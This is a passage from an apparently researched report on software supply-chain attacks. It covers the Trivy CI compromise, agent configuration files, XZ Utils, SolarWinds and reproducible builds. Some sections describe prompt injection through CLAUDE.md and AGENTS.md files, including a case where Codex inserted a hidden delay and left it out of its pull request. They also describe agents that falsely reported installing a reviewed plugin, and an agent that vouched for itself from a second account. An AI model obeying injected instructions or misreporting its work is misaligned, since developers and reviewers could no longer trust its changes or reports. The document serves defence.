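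Sharma attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw, which ran code on Trivy's test machine a day later. Nineteen minutes after that run, someone used a stolen token to change the repository directly. A Trivy maintainer quoted by BoostSecurity believes both accounts probably belonged to the same attacker. But if the token was stolen through the earlier account, there is even less evidence that an autonomous agent stole it.

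The token had far more access than its job required. The vulnerable workflow only checked for changes in Trivy's programming interface, but the attacker could use its token to hide the repository, delete years of releases and upload a suspicious extension for a code editor. BoostSecurity found that at least 33 workflows across the organisation used the same token. A narrower token would have limited the damage, so containment failed as well as coverage. BoostSecurity says its scanner had flagged the workflow on 29 November 2025, three months before the theft.

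Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, confirmed the main events in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Attackers took a privileged token in late February by exploiting a misconfigured workflow. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced credentials, but the replacement was "not fully comprehensive", and some of the credentials the attackers held still worked. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, and altered two actions, which are reusable workflow steps that other projects use to install or run Trivy. Aqua says it contained the attack about three hours later. On 22 March, the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged programs.

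How the attacker kept access is less certain. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) considers it highly likely that Aqua never replaced the token stolen in February. Mondoo's vulnerability entry, *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), offers another explanation: Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at once, so an attacker who still held a working one could have copied the new ones over several days. Aqua's statement is consistent with both. A complete list of credentials would help prevent the first problem, and cancelling every old credential before issuing any replacements would prevent the second. Aqua published its first warnings quickly, but detail that outsiders could use came only 13 days after the March attack (Robert, 2026).

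The attacker's identity is also an inference. The March malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a group known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools, but says the label could be false. Aqua treats February and March as one attack, but stolen tokens can be passed to others, so the person or agent behind the February pull requests may not have written the March malware.

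### How the malicious versions spread

Projects usually refer to a GitHub action by a tag, a version label that the action's maintainers can move from one commit to another. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's main action to malicious commits, though BoostSecurity counts 75 of 76. A project that had reviewed the action under one of those tags ran different code the next time its CI started, although nothing in its own repository had changed. BoostSecurity says more than 10,000 workflows refer to the action.

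The malicious code ran first and the real scan followed, so users saw the results they expected. Many projects use Trivy as a security check to stop vulnerable software from going further. In CI, a scanner may run in the same environment as secrets it does not need, and here the malicious code gave the attacker access to them.

Automation also spread the malicious release through Homebrew, a service that installs software on Macs and Linux computers. According to BoostSecurity, a Homebrew bot that proposes new versions opened a pull request for the release at 18:05 UTC, basic tests passed on six platforms, and Homebrew merged the request about 90 minutes later without human review. Aqua says the attack did not affect its own commercial products because they use a separate copy of Trivy, which lags behind the public version and takes in changes only after a security review. The delay probably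 helped as much as the review, because it gave other people time to discover the attack.

Other users had less protection. By Aqua's figures, malicious versions of the main action remained available for about 12 hours, until the morning after Aqua says it contained the attack. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded certain Trivy images between 19 and 23 March that the malware may have stolen their passwords and keys.

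Aqua also warned that attackers were already using stolen publishing keys to spread malware through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The compromise also spread to LiteLLM, an open-source library that programs use to call different companies' language models. Even if a project reviews every line of its own code, someone who holds its publishing key can release a version that its reviewers never saw.

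The attack resembled one from March 2025, when attackers moved the tags of another popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, to code that exposed secrets. In a plan for improving Actions, GitHub (2026) groups the two incidents with a third, at the software project Nx, as attacks on CI automation itself. A project that referred to either action by an exact commit, chosen before the attack, would not have run the altered code. Many projects still used movable tags a year later, which suggests that advice alone had not changed common practice.

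### GitHub's defences

GitHub had tightened `pull_request_target` before the Trivy theft. Previously, anyone opening a pull request could target an old branch, and GitHub would run the workflow stored there, even if the project had since fixed a flaw in the default branch's copy. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced in November that the workflow would always come from the default branch. The change took effect on 8 December 2025, so a fix in that branch now protects every pull request. It did not protect Trivy in February, because the workflow in Trivy's default branch was still unsafe. GitHub also warned that using the trigger with forks still carried an increased risk.

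In June 2026, GitHub released a version of the standard action for fetching code that blocks workflows from fetching a fork's pull request in jobs started by `pull_request_target` and in certain follow-up jobs (GitHub, 2026). GitHub planned to add the block to older versions on 16 July, but the newsletter Main Branch reports that it did so on 20 July. The block does not apply if a workflow downloads the code with another tool, starts from a comment or fetches an unrelated repository. Developers can also turn it off with a setting that GitHub gave a name containing "unsafe" so that reviewers would notice it.

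Projects that pin the action to an exact commit did not get the refusal automatically. Aqua recommends exact commits because nobody can point them at different code, but this also means that a project doesn't get security fixes until it changes the pin. Such projects need a tool or a person to propose updates, and someone to review them.

On 28 July, GitHub announced that it would hold workflow runs it considers potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that GitHub was responding to attackers who used stolen credentials to add malicious workflows. Approval requires an authenticated session on GitHub's website, so a stolen token alone should not be enough to approve a run. The hold covers only public repositories, and GitHub has not disclosed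 what it looks for or how many false alarms it expects. Without that information, outsiders cannot estimate how many attacks the hold will miss, or how soon maintainers will start approving held runs out of habit.

GitHub then addressed movable tags with lockfiles, which record the exact commit for every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions bring in. Moving a tag then no longer changes what runs. Lockfiles became available in preview on 14 October, and GitHub (2026) announced the finished feature two weeks later. Administrators can require their use. GitHub (2026) warns that locking an action does not show that it is safe, so a project could lock in a malicious commit. The Trivy attacker used a similar trick in the release workflow, which referred to an exact but malicious commit.

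The broadest change is a rule that blocks `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories. Smith's *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (2026) reported a start date of 2 November. GitHub later moved it to 2 December and scheduled two-hour trial blocks on 9 and 16 November (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). In late November, the rule was still only logging the runs it would have blocked. As of 5 December, it is unclear whether enforcement began on schedule.

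Even when enforced, the block does not apply to private repositories or override a policy that a project has already set. A project can also allow the trigger for particular workflows. These exceptions will probably include many of the workflows that most need attention, since a project has little reason to make one unless the workflow uses the project's secrets or write access.

A larger gap is that the block does not cover other triggers, such as comments. According to Sharma's descriptions, four of the seven February targets used `pull_request_target`: awesome-go, Ambient Code, Trivy and RustPython. The block would have stopped those attacks unless the projects had made exceptions. The other three had workflows that start when someone writes a comment, and the attacker's code ran or probably ran in all three. Datadog repaired its workflow within nine hours, partly by ignoring commands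 from anyone outside the project. GitHub's documentation warns that any trigger with access to secrets is dangerous if the job runs untrusted code.

These defences guard mostly against strangers. A company's own coding agent often works on a branch inside a private repository. The June refusal does not apply because the branch is not in a fork, and the hold on suspicious runs and the December block do not cover private repositories. Unless the company has arranged otherwise, the agent's code may run alongside CI secrets before anyone reads it. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, is an exception, because GitHub by default holds its workflows until a person approves them.

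For other agents, companies can use the policy system that the December block is built on. By default, anyone who can write to a repository can also start its workflows. GitHub lets administrators separate these permissions (GitHub, 2026), so an agent could propose code while only a person could start a privileged test. This works only if the person reads the change first, and developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often approved agents' actions without looking closely. Keeping secrets off the test machine is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone's attention.

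## Configuration files that coding agents act on

Companies can keep secrets off their test machines, but a developer's computer usually holds passwords, private code and access to company systems. A coding agent started there normally has all the developer's permissions, and it reads several files in the project folder before the developer types a request. Some of those files can start programs, so whoever wrote them can run code on the developer's computer even if nobody has merged them.

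### Settings that work as programs

A configuration file can name a program to start, give the address of a tool to load, or contain English instructions for a language model to follow. Whoever writes such a file decides what someone else's computer does next, much as the writer of a build script does. The file's contents often take effect with privilege when a person opens the folder.

Coding agents act on several kinds of configuration file. Git, the program most projects use to record their history, keeps a repository's settings in a hidden folder inside the project, and some of these settings name commands for Git to run. The agent's own tool settings determine what it may do without asking and which helper programs it starts. Many of these helpers are MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Plugins are add-ons that can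 bundle these servers with further instructions. Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, describe a project's conventions in ordinary language, and the agent passes them to the model as trusted guidance.

Reviewing these files may not be enough if they refer to something elsewhere. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin may connect to a server on the internet, and the server's operator can change what it returns without a commit, a review or a CI run.

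Criminals already use such files. Google's threat researchers described a group whose password-stealing malware adds or changes files in the hidden folders that AI coding assistants keep inside projects (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). These files blend in with the many others that developers' tools create.

### Git commands that no prompt covered

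In September 2026, the security company Manifold disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). One Git setting, meant to improve performance, specifies a command that reports which files have changed. When an agent starts, it uses Git in the background to check the current branch and any changes, and Git runs whatever command the repository's settings specify.

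That command ran with the developer's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. It ran before the developer had agreed to trust the folder in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, and before the developer had logged in to Qwen Code. In Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke. In goose, an open-source agent, it ran before the agent had contacted its model, so a better-behaved model would not have prevented it.

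The failure was that the agents' makers had put checks on the commands that the models proposed, but not on the agents' own background calls.

An ordinary clone, the usual way of copying a repository from a site such as GitHub, does not copy these settings. The attack therefore works only if the victim receives the project as a folder with its hidden Git files intact, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* notes that colleagues and consultants often share files this way, so a targeted attack is plausible, but reaching thousands of strangers would be hard.

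Goose's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.44.0, and Cursor's maker also released a fix. Anthropic had closed the startup route in Claude Code by version 2.1.196. OpenAI separately reported the same kind of flaw in Codex and fixed it in version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool. When Manifold tested again on 1 September, it could still run commands through Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second route in Claude Code.

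Anthropic had dealt with part of this problem in November 2025, when it stopped Claude Code from running one of these Git commands before the trust prompt. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, reported in April that a related problem remained, and Manifold found the same startup behaviour in a version released in June 2026. The Hacker News adds that older versions of Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' programming tools had a similar weakness. A test that opens a rigged folder before each release and checks that nothing runs would probably have caught the problem when it returned.

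Manifold had already found another flaw in Cursor, which let a cloned repository run commands before the trust prompt, even with the sandbox switched on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor fixed this within three days, but classed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. The fix protected users who updated, but the rest had no official warning explaining why they should.

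### A pinned version that nobody compared

Developers get plugins from marketplaces, online catalogues where a plugin's author can release a new version at any time. A marketplace can guard against a harmful update by reviewing one commit and recording its hash, a 40-character fingerprint of that version. The agent should then install only that commit.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that whoever controlled a plugin's repository could make Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI install code that differed from the reviewed version. The agents requested the right commit but did not check that they had received it. They then reported that they had installed the reviewed version. The attack did not require the developer to click anything.

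Identity failed here even though the reviewer may have done everything right. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, which rules out most strangers, but marketplaces pin versions because a maintainer may turn hostile or lose control of an account. AIR says it had earlier found 925 agent skills, a type of add-on, that outsiders could hijack by taking over the repositories behind them.

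*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code that checks which commit is actually in the folder and stops if it doesn't match the pin. Anthropic added the check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and says its customers were safe, so it has an interest in presenting public marketplaces as dangerous. But it is right that a marketplace can't fully solve this problem, because the agent does the installing. A marketplace could accept plugins only from GitHub, whose naming rules block one version of the attack, but this restriction would not protect Gemini CLI, where the fault was in a later step.

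Even a correct hash comparison covers only the files. If a reviewed plugin gets its instructions from an outside server, those instructions can change and the hash will still match. Signatures that bind an approval to exact content, such as those used in Google's Binary Authorization, have the same limit.

### Consent without the details

Before applying a folder's settings, many agents ask whether the user trusts the folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, examined this prompt in four tools. In all four, "Yes" was the default answer, and pressing Enter could immediately start MCP servers defined by the project, with the user's full permissions and no sandbox.

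| Tool | Prompt mentions the project's servers | Prompt lists them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Claude Code used to warn that a project's server file could run code, and let the user trust the folder with the servers disabled. Since version 2.1, the prompt has read, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?", followed by a statement that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But a server can reach any file the user can, including keys and files in other projects.

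The user has to do the checking, and detection fails because the prompt omits the information they would need. Suppose developers refuse 5% of the folders they open. If the prompt is identical for every folder and a malicious project looks ordinary, they will refuse about 5% of malicious folders too. Their catch rate then equals their false alarm rate, which is no better than refusing folders at random. A developer who knows from another source where the project came from can do better.

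Gemini CLI's list gives the user more to judge, but its value is still limited because the project's author chooses the names and can call a malicious server "linter", after a common type of code checker. Showing the command each server would run should help experienced developers more. Prompts for individual actions can also fail. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a flaw that bypassed them.

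In CI, nobody is present to answer a trust prompt. Adversa found that Claude Code's official GitHub action skips the prompt and enables the project's servers automatically. If a workflow runs the action on a stranger's pull request, a server defined in that pull request can start on the same machine as any secrets the workflow holds.

### What the vendors replied

Anthropic declined Adversa's report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs the product to resist. In its view, a user who accepts the prompt has consented to the whole project configuration, including the servers. Anthropic had fixed a 2025 flaw in which servers started before the prompt, and so without that consent, but it intends them to start once the user accepts.

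There are good reasons for this rule. A developer who trusts a project will usually install its dependencies and run its tests, and either step can run the author's code with the same permissions, so another warning about servers would not protect that developer for long. The rule also gives researchers and engineers a clear way to decide what counts as a flaw. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft took a similar position on a Copilot Chat problem in October 2025, replying that the behaviour fitted the intended design of workspace trust.

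Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users cannot give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. This objection is strongest for people who open a project to read it, or to ask an agent whether it is safe to run, because they have not yet decided to run anything.

Adversa also points out an inconsistency in Claude Code's warnings. If a project's settings would let Claude act without asking permission, Claude Code displays a separate red warning, with "No, exit" as the default. It doesn't do this for servers, which can run code without the model deciding anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different parts of the product and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. That explains why the warning exists, but users still get less information about servers, which are the more direct danger.

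OpenAI gave NVIDIA a different kind of answer in 2025. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team wrote a malicious library and added it to a small program. A developer asked Codex to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library created an instruction file, and Codex followed it. Codex inserted a five-minute delay into the program and did not mention the delay in its pull request description.

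NVIDIA reported this on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA called the conclusion "a fair assessment", since the attacker must already be able to run code. In the test, the library was also part of the finished program, so it could have caused a delay there without the agent.

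The comparison works less well for libraries that a project uses only for building or testing. Such a library may run only in an isolated environment, with no secrets and no internet access. If it can redirect the agent, the library author's changes can leave that environment in a pull request that a trusted colleague appears to have asked for. Removing the library later would not remove those changes. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that OpenAI eventually went further after new research in 2026, strengthening its own repository workflows and documenting AGENTS.md as untrusted input. Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended.

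### The reviewer that refused

Someone who submits a change may also be able to rewrite the instruction file that an automated reviewer follows, which threatens the reviewer's independence. During the campaign that hit Trivy in February 2026, the attacker tried this on the Ambient Code platform. Sharma reports that the first pull request replaced 109 lines of the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions to alter another file, commit the change and post a comment saying the pull request was ready to merge. The workflow fetched the attacker's version and directed the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read it as the project's main instructions.

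Claude identified the instructions as an attack and opened its review with a warning. The attacker then tried text that resembled an ordinary review policy. Claude refused that too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

The workflow also limited Claude to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments, so it could not have changed any files even if the attack had persuaded it. But it could still have posted the false approval, which needed only a comment. The main defence against this was the model's judgement, and a maintainer or merge bot that relied on such comments would have depended on that judgement.

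Two refusals in two attempts are weak evidence that the reviewer is reliable. Even if the attempts were independent, a standard 95% bound would rule out only attack success rates above about 78%. The attack was also fairly obvious, since the reviewer could see in the changed lines that someone had just replaced the project's documentation with odd requests. A single sentence telling reviewers to ignore a certain folder would be harder to recognise as an attack, especially if it had been in the main branch for months. In NVIDIA's test, Codex obeyed such a file, though it was an older system doing a different job.

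The workflow can avoid this risk by loading the reviewer's instructions from the main branch and treating the pull request's version only as text to examine. The pull request's author then cannot change the reviewer's instructions without first getting a change merged.

### Defences

Adversa recommends that Claude Code ignore any project file that enables servers or approves tools in advance, and accept such permissions only from the user's own settings, an administrator or the command line. The rule has to cover every settings file in the project folder, including the one Claude Code keeps there for personal preferences, because a malicious project can supply its own copy. Each developer on a team would then have to enable shared tools once instead of receiving them with the project.

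Administrators can already impose much of this through managed settings, which take priority over anything in a repository. Agent makers can do something similar by overriding dangerous Git settings whenever the agent runs Git in the background, as Manifold advises. They also have to stop the agent from loosening its own rules. Microsoft fixed a 2025 flaw in Copilot by requiring the user's approval before an agent changes security-related configuration, according to Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability*.

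Confinement limits the damage when a harmful setting gets through. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* warns that a successful attack on an agent with the user's permissions can be as serious as a compromised developer machine. A sandbox around only the model's commands would not have contained the Git commands or the MCP servers, so the whole agent, including its helpers and background calls, needs to run in a virtual machine or container that holds few credentials. For CI, SecurityWeek repeats Adversa's advice to run Claude Code unattended only on branches whose commits people have already reviewed.

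Configuration also needs the same review as code. Backslash Security, which sells security tools, advises organisations to audit instruction files as they would build files. After the Ambient Code attack, Claude itself recommended requiring a maintainer's approval for changes to CLAUDE.md. Adversa suggests an automatic check that fails whenever a pull request changes the project's server definitions, so a person must review them before CI runs them.

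This review has to happen before the file takes effect. A colleague who downloads a branch and opens it in an agent to review it may start the servers it configures before reading any of the changes, particularly if the folder is already saved as trusted. It is safer to read configuration changes on the hosting site first. Git's own settings don't appear in a pull request, so Manifold advises anyone who receives a project as a folder to inspect those settings before starting an agent in it.

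## XZ Utils and SolarWinds: when the reviewed source is not what ships

Git's hidden settings can escape review because they don't appear in a pull request. Published software can also escape it, because reviewers read the source code in a repository but users install a package built from it. In 2024, an attacker used that gap to put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, intruders altered SolarWinds' software while the company's own server was compiling it.

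### How a contributor became a maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format, with help from others, between 2005 and 2008, and was still maintaining the software in 2021. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first patch from someone using the name Jia Tan to 29 October 2021. That patch added a settings file for text editors. More patches followed that seem harmless even in retrospect. Collin first merged one of them in February 2022.

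In April, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list about how long Jia Tan's patches were taking, although Collin had already merged four. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version, and Collin apologised for being slow and said his resources were too limited. When Kumar wrote in June that the maintainer had lost interest, Collin denied it, saying that his ability to care had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health problems, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar and Ens kept pressing him to hand over control. Cox thinks both were probably fake identities, because many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. If so, the attacker posed as both the helpful newcomer and the impatient users, much as the agent in the AISI incident later vouched for itself from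 a second account.

By 30 December 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could merge changes directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release and then had Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects send its bug reports to Jia Tan. The same person now wrote and merged changes, packaged and signed the releases, and received warnings about faults. Clark and Wilson's separation of duty would divide those jobs among different people, but XZ had only two maintainers.

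### What reviewers could have read

The backdoor came in two parts. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the larger part to the public repository, hidden inside binary files in the test folder. A compression library needs odd and damaged files for its tests, and the project's notes had long explained that many of these files had no better source code than the files themselves. Anyone could download them, but reading them would have revealed very little. One clue that needed no decoding was that version 5.6.0 did not use the new files in any test, as Freund (2024) points out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

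The other part was an altered build script that extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the library. The script was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Jia Tan made and signed for each version. In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin writes that the repository never contained the script and that the test files are harmless without it.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script, along with many innocent differences. Maintainers of such projects routinely generate build scripts and add them to the archive so that users don't have to install the tools that generate them. The script's presence was therefore normal, and reviewers would have had to read its contents to find anything wrong. They didn't usually do so because they expected it to be machine-generated.

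Linux distributions, which assemble complete systems from thousands of packages, built XZ from the archive. Their build machines worked correctly and compiled the backdoor along with the rest of the code.

In early March, a memory-checking tool began reporting errors in the library on Red Hat's systems. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, then replaced the two test files, saying that the originals came from random data and that the new ones used a fixed seed so others could recreate them. According to Cox, the first change was a distraction and the new test files were the real repair. A reviewer could have checked Jia Tan's explanation by asking for the program that generated the files, running it and comparing the results. Projects could generally require such a program for binary test data, so that reviewers could read the code that produces files they can't read directly.

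### A delay of half a second

Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a Debian system were using too much processing time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who wrote "I am *not* a security researcher", at first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to XZ. He warned the public on 29 March, 34 days after the first backdoored release.

The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in. By the time of the warning, it had reached development versions of Debian and pre-release versions of Fedora, but few of the stable systems that most servers run. Freund traced the delay to the backdoor's slow search through the computer's memory. If the search had been faster, the backdoor might have gone unnoticed long enough to reach those servers.

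Another change might have stopped the attack even if no one had suspected it. The login server did not use XZ itself, but several distributions had modified the server to work with systemd, a component that manages Linux services, and systemd's library loaded XZ's. In late February a developer proposed removing the link between the two libraries as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies, and the systemd project merged the change on 5 March. Cox believes it would have defeated the attack. Loading less code into privileged programs is a form of containment, because it gives a bad library fewer places to do harm.

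Arch Linux responded by building XZ from the repository instead of the archive. That would have kept this backdoor out, since the repository lacked the trigger. But Jia Tan could also write to the repository and might have put the trigger there if everyone had built from it. Building from the repository prevents an attacker from hiding code in the archive, so the code has to get past whoever reads the commits. If the attacker can merge without approval, there may be nobody reading them.

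### Clean source, corrupted build

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes malware that intruders placed on the server where SolarWinds compiled Orion. When a build began, the malware replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original after the build. A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have found nothing wrong, and the intruders took care to avoid build errors that might have prompted someone to investigate.

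Krebs on Security (2021) reports that an Orion update in October 2019 already contained the intruders' test code, and that they were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020. SolarWinds signed the altered program and sent it to customers as an ordinary update.

Anyone who installs a program trusts that the source is sound, that the builder compiled only that source, and that the package is the one the builder made. The distributions that shipped XZ had sound builders but gave them source that differed from the public repository. At SolarWinds, the builder was corrupted, though the source was sound. Both products carried valid signatures, XZ's from Jia Tan and SolarWinds' from the company. A signature shows that someone with the key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, so it protects only the delivery of the package, and both attacks happened before that.

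### Compiling the same source twice

One way to check a builder is to have someone else compile the same source and compare the result with the published file. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, gives the standard definition of a reproducible build as one where any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. A clean machine compiling Orion from SolarWinds' own source would have produced a different program from the one customers received, because the malware was only on the company's server. But Orion's source was not public, so the company would have had to rebuild it on a second system or give the source to someone it trusted.

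The comparison works only if compiling is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. Many builds are not deterministic for ordinary reasons, such as writing the current time or a folder name into the program. The rebuilder must also start from the source that people reviewed. A rebuilder that compiled XZ from the release archive under the same conditions as Debian would have reproduced the backdoor exactly and reported a match.

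A third assumption is that whatever corrupted the original build does not also affect the rebuild. Muto and Suzaki object that rebuilding cannot establish whether the original build used the intended tools and inputs, and so may repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing. They propose recording which files the original build actually opened. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method, covers their work and a paper on the software project DevGuard. That paper describes building each release on two separate platforms and comparing the results, and argues that this protects better against tampering during a build than signed provenance alone.

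Finally, someone has to act on the result. The June report describes an experimental Debian tool that does this by checking each package with two independent rebuilders before installing it. To get an altered package past the tool, an attacker would have to corrupt the original builder and both rebuilders in the same way, or find a weakness they share. The tool also won't install a program if any package it depends on is not reproducible, so a few unreproducible packages can block many programs. If 97.2% of packages are reproducible and failures are independent, a program with 20 dependencies has about a 55% chance (0.972²¹) of being installable. The real figure is probably higher for common programs, since they share many of the same dependencies.

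### How far reproducible builds have spread

Debian's next stable release comes from a collection of packages called "testing". On 9 May 2026, Debian's release team began blocking new packages from testing if they cannot be reproduced, and existing packages if they stop being reproducible. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The team allows exceptions on request, and older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

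| Collection | Share reproducible | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary 64-bit PCs | 97.2% | May 2026 |
| Debian's current stable release, same machines | 95.6% | May 2026 |
| Security updates to that stable release, same machines | 82.7% | May 2026 |
| Nix, a package system for Linux and other platforms | up to 93% | 2024 |
| IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps | 66.7% | June 2026 |

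The Debian figures are Levsen's, and the other two come from Reproducible Builds. Each project counts somewhat differently, so the table is better for tracking progress within a project than for judging which project is safest. The low figure for security updates reflects only 15 failing source packages, but people have good reason to install these updates quickly.

The last few per cent of packages matter because a program that someone had altered during its build could go unnoticed among them. In Debian's next release, 512 source packages for ordinary PCs still failed to reproduce in May. Nearly all of these failures probably have innocent causes, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering. A failure in a package that has always reproduced before is much more informative, which is a good reason to block such regressions even while hundreds of old failures remain.

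Python's main package registry, PyPI, still lacks a defined way to do reproducible builds, according to Cannon's *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (2026). Cannon thinks the registry could support them without extra work for the people who upload packages. Cannon adds that a record of the tools used in each build would be valuable even when a rebuild isn't bit-for-bit identical, because users could look up which packages were built with a tool later found to be compromised. The Linux distribution openSUSE added support for verifying reproducibility to its build service, according to Reproducible Builds' April report.

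Debian runs two kinds of test. One deliberately varies the build conditions to find out what breaks reproducibility. The other, which produced the percentages above, recreates the recorded conditions of the original build as closely as possible. In a follow-up message, Gevers defended this second test against the complaint that it is too easy, arguing that users care whether "the binaries *they* use" can be reproduced. It is the right test for detecting a tampered build server but a weak one for detecting a tampered compiler, because the rebuilder installs the same compiler to recreate the original conditions.

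### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described that problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, and people usually compile a new version of it with an older one. Thompson first showed how information can remain in a compiled compiler after it has been removed from the source. To add a new symbol to a compiler, a programmer has to write its meaning into the source once, as a number. Once that version is compiled, the source can define the symbol in terms of itself, because the compiled compiler already contains the number and includes it in each new version it compiles.

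Malicious code can survive in the same way. Suppose someone changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon notice. So the attacker adds a second change, which inserts both changes whenever the compiler compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and restores the original source. The source of both programs is then clean, but each new compiler built from the clean source still contains the attack.

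Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. He added that the attack could have been hidden in another program that handles programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder still to find. Karger and Schell had already described a compiler that could reinfect itself, in a 1974 security study for the US Air Force. The argument shows that reading source cannot rule out such an attack, but not how common such attacks are. The attackers behind XZ and SolarWinds succeeded with much simpler methods.

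### Wheeler's second compiler

Thompson's attack depends on every new compiler descending from a corrupted one. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that breaks this line of descent, building on an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Let *A* be the published source of the compiler under test, and *P* the source of its parent, the compiler that supposedly produced it. *A* and *P* are often the same. Let *T* be a second, trusted compiler with a different history. The tester compiles *P* with *T* to get a compiler *X*, then compiles *A* with *X* to get *Y*. Finally, the tester compares *Y*, bit for bit, with the compiler that people actually use.

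Different compilers usually translate the same source into different machine instructions, so *X* will probably not match the original parent. But *X* and a parent faithfully compiled from *P* both implement *P*, so they should behave alike and turn *A* into identical files. If the compiler in use contains something its source does not account for, *Y* will lack it and the two will not match.

Wheeler proved this formally under stated assumptions. *T* must interpret the programming language as *P* requires, and the compiler that *P* describes must be deterministic. The tester also needs trustworthy machines and a trustworthy way to compare the files. *T* itself can be slow, faulty or even malicious, as long as none of this affects the result of the test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers so that they produced the same wrong result, whereas two human reviewers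 can miss the same flaw without anyone arranging it.

The method worked on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small one that someone had deliberately corrupted. A mismatch can also come from a compiler bug or an uncontrolled input, so it does not prove an attack. Wheeler therefore advises testers to first repeat the compiler's supposed original build. He found that this often failed because many organisations had not recorded everything they needed.

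Building from the reviewed commit and rebuilding the result elsewhere would have dealt with the weaknesses that attackers exploited in XZ and SolarWinds, so most projects should add those steps before double compilation. Double compilation makes more sense for the few compilers that almost everything else depends on, because one careful test of a compiler can benefit everyone who uses that version.

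### When the flaw is in the source

All of these methods serve the identity condition, so they can show that a program corresponds to its source but not that the source is safe. Levsen makes this point about reproducible builds, noting that insecure software stays insecure however faithfully people rebuild it. If the maintainer in the AISI incident had merged the agent's pull request, every honest rebuilder would have compiled the same malicious program and confirmed the match. Rebuilds of the code in the 2021 experiment would also have matched, despite the unchecked number that most reviewers missed.

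Review is still worth more when the shipped program matches its source. An attacker then has to put malicious code in text that people can read, and what reviewers find in that text also applies to the program users run. Wheeler notes that source is typically far easier to review than compiled code. But someone has to read it, and few organisations can read the source of all the software they depend on.

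### Reputation in place of reading

Thompson suggested that it may be "more important to trust the people who wrote the software" than to trust a statement that it is clean. Most users and many maintainers rely on that kind of trust. Such a maintainer reads a stranger's first patches closely, relaxes after a dozen good ones, and eventually lets the contributor merge without asking.

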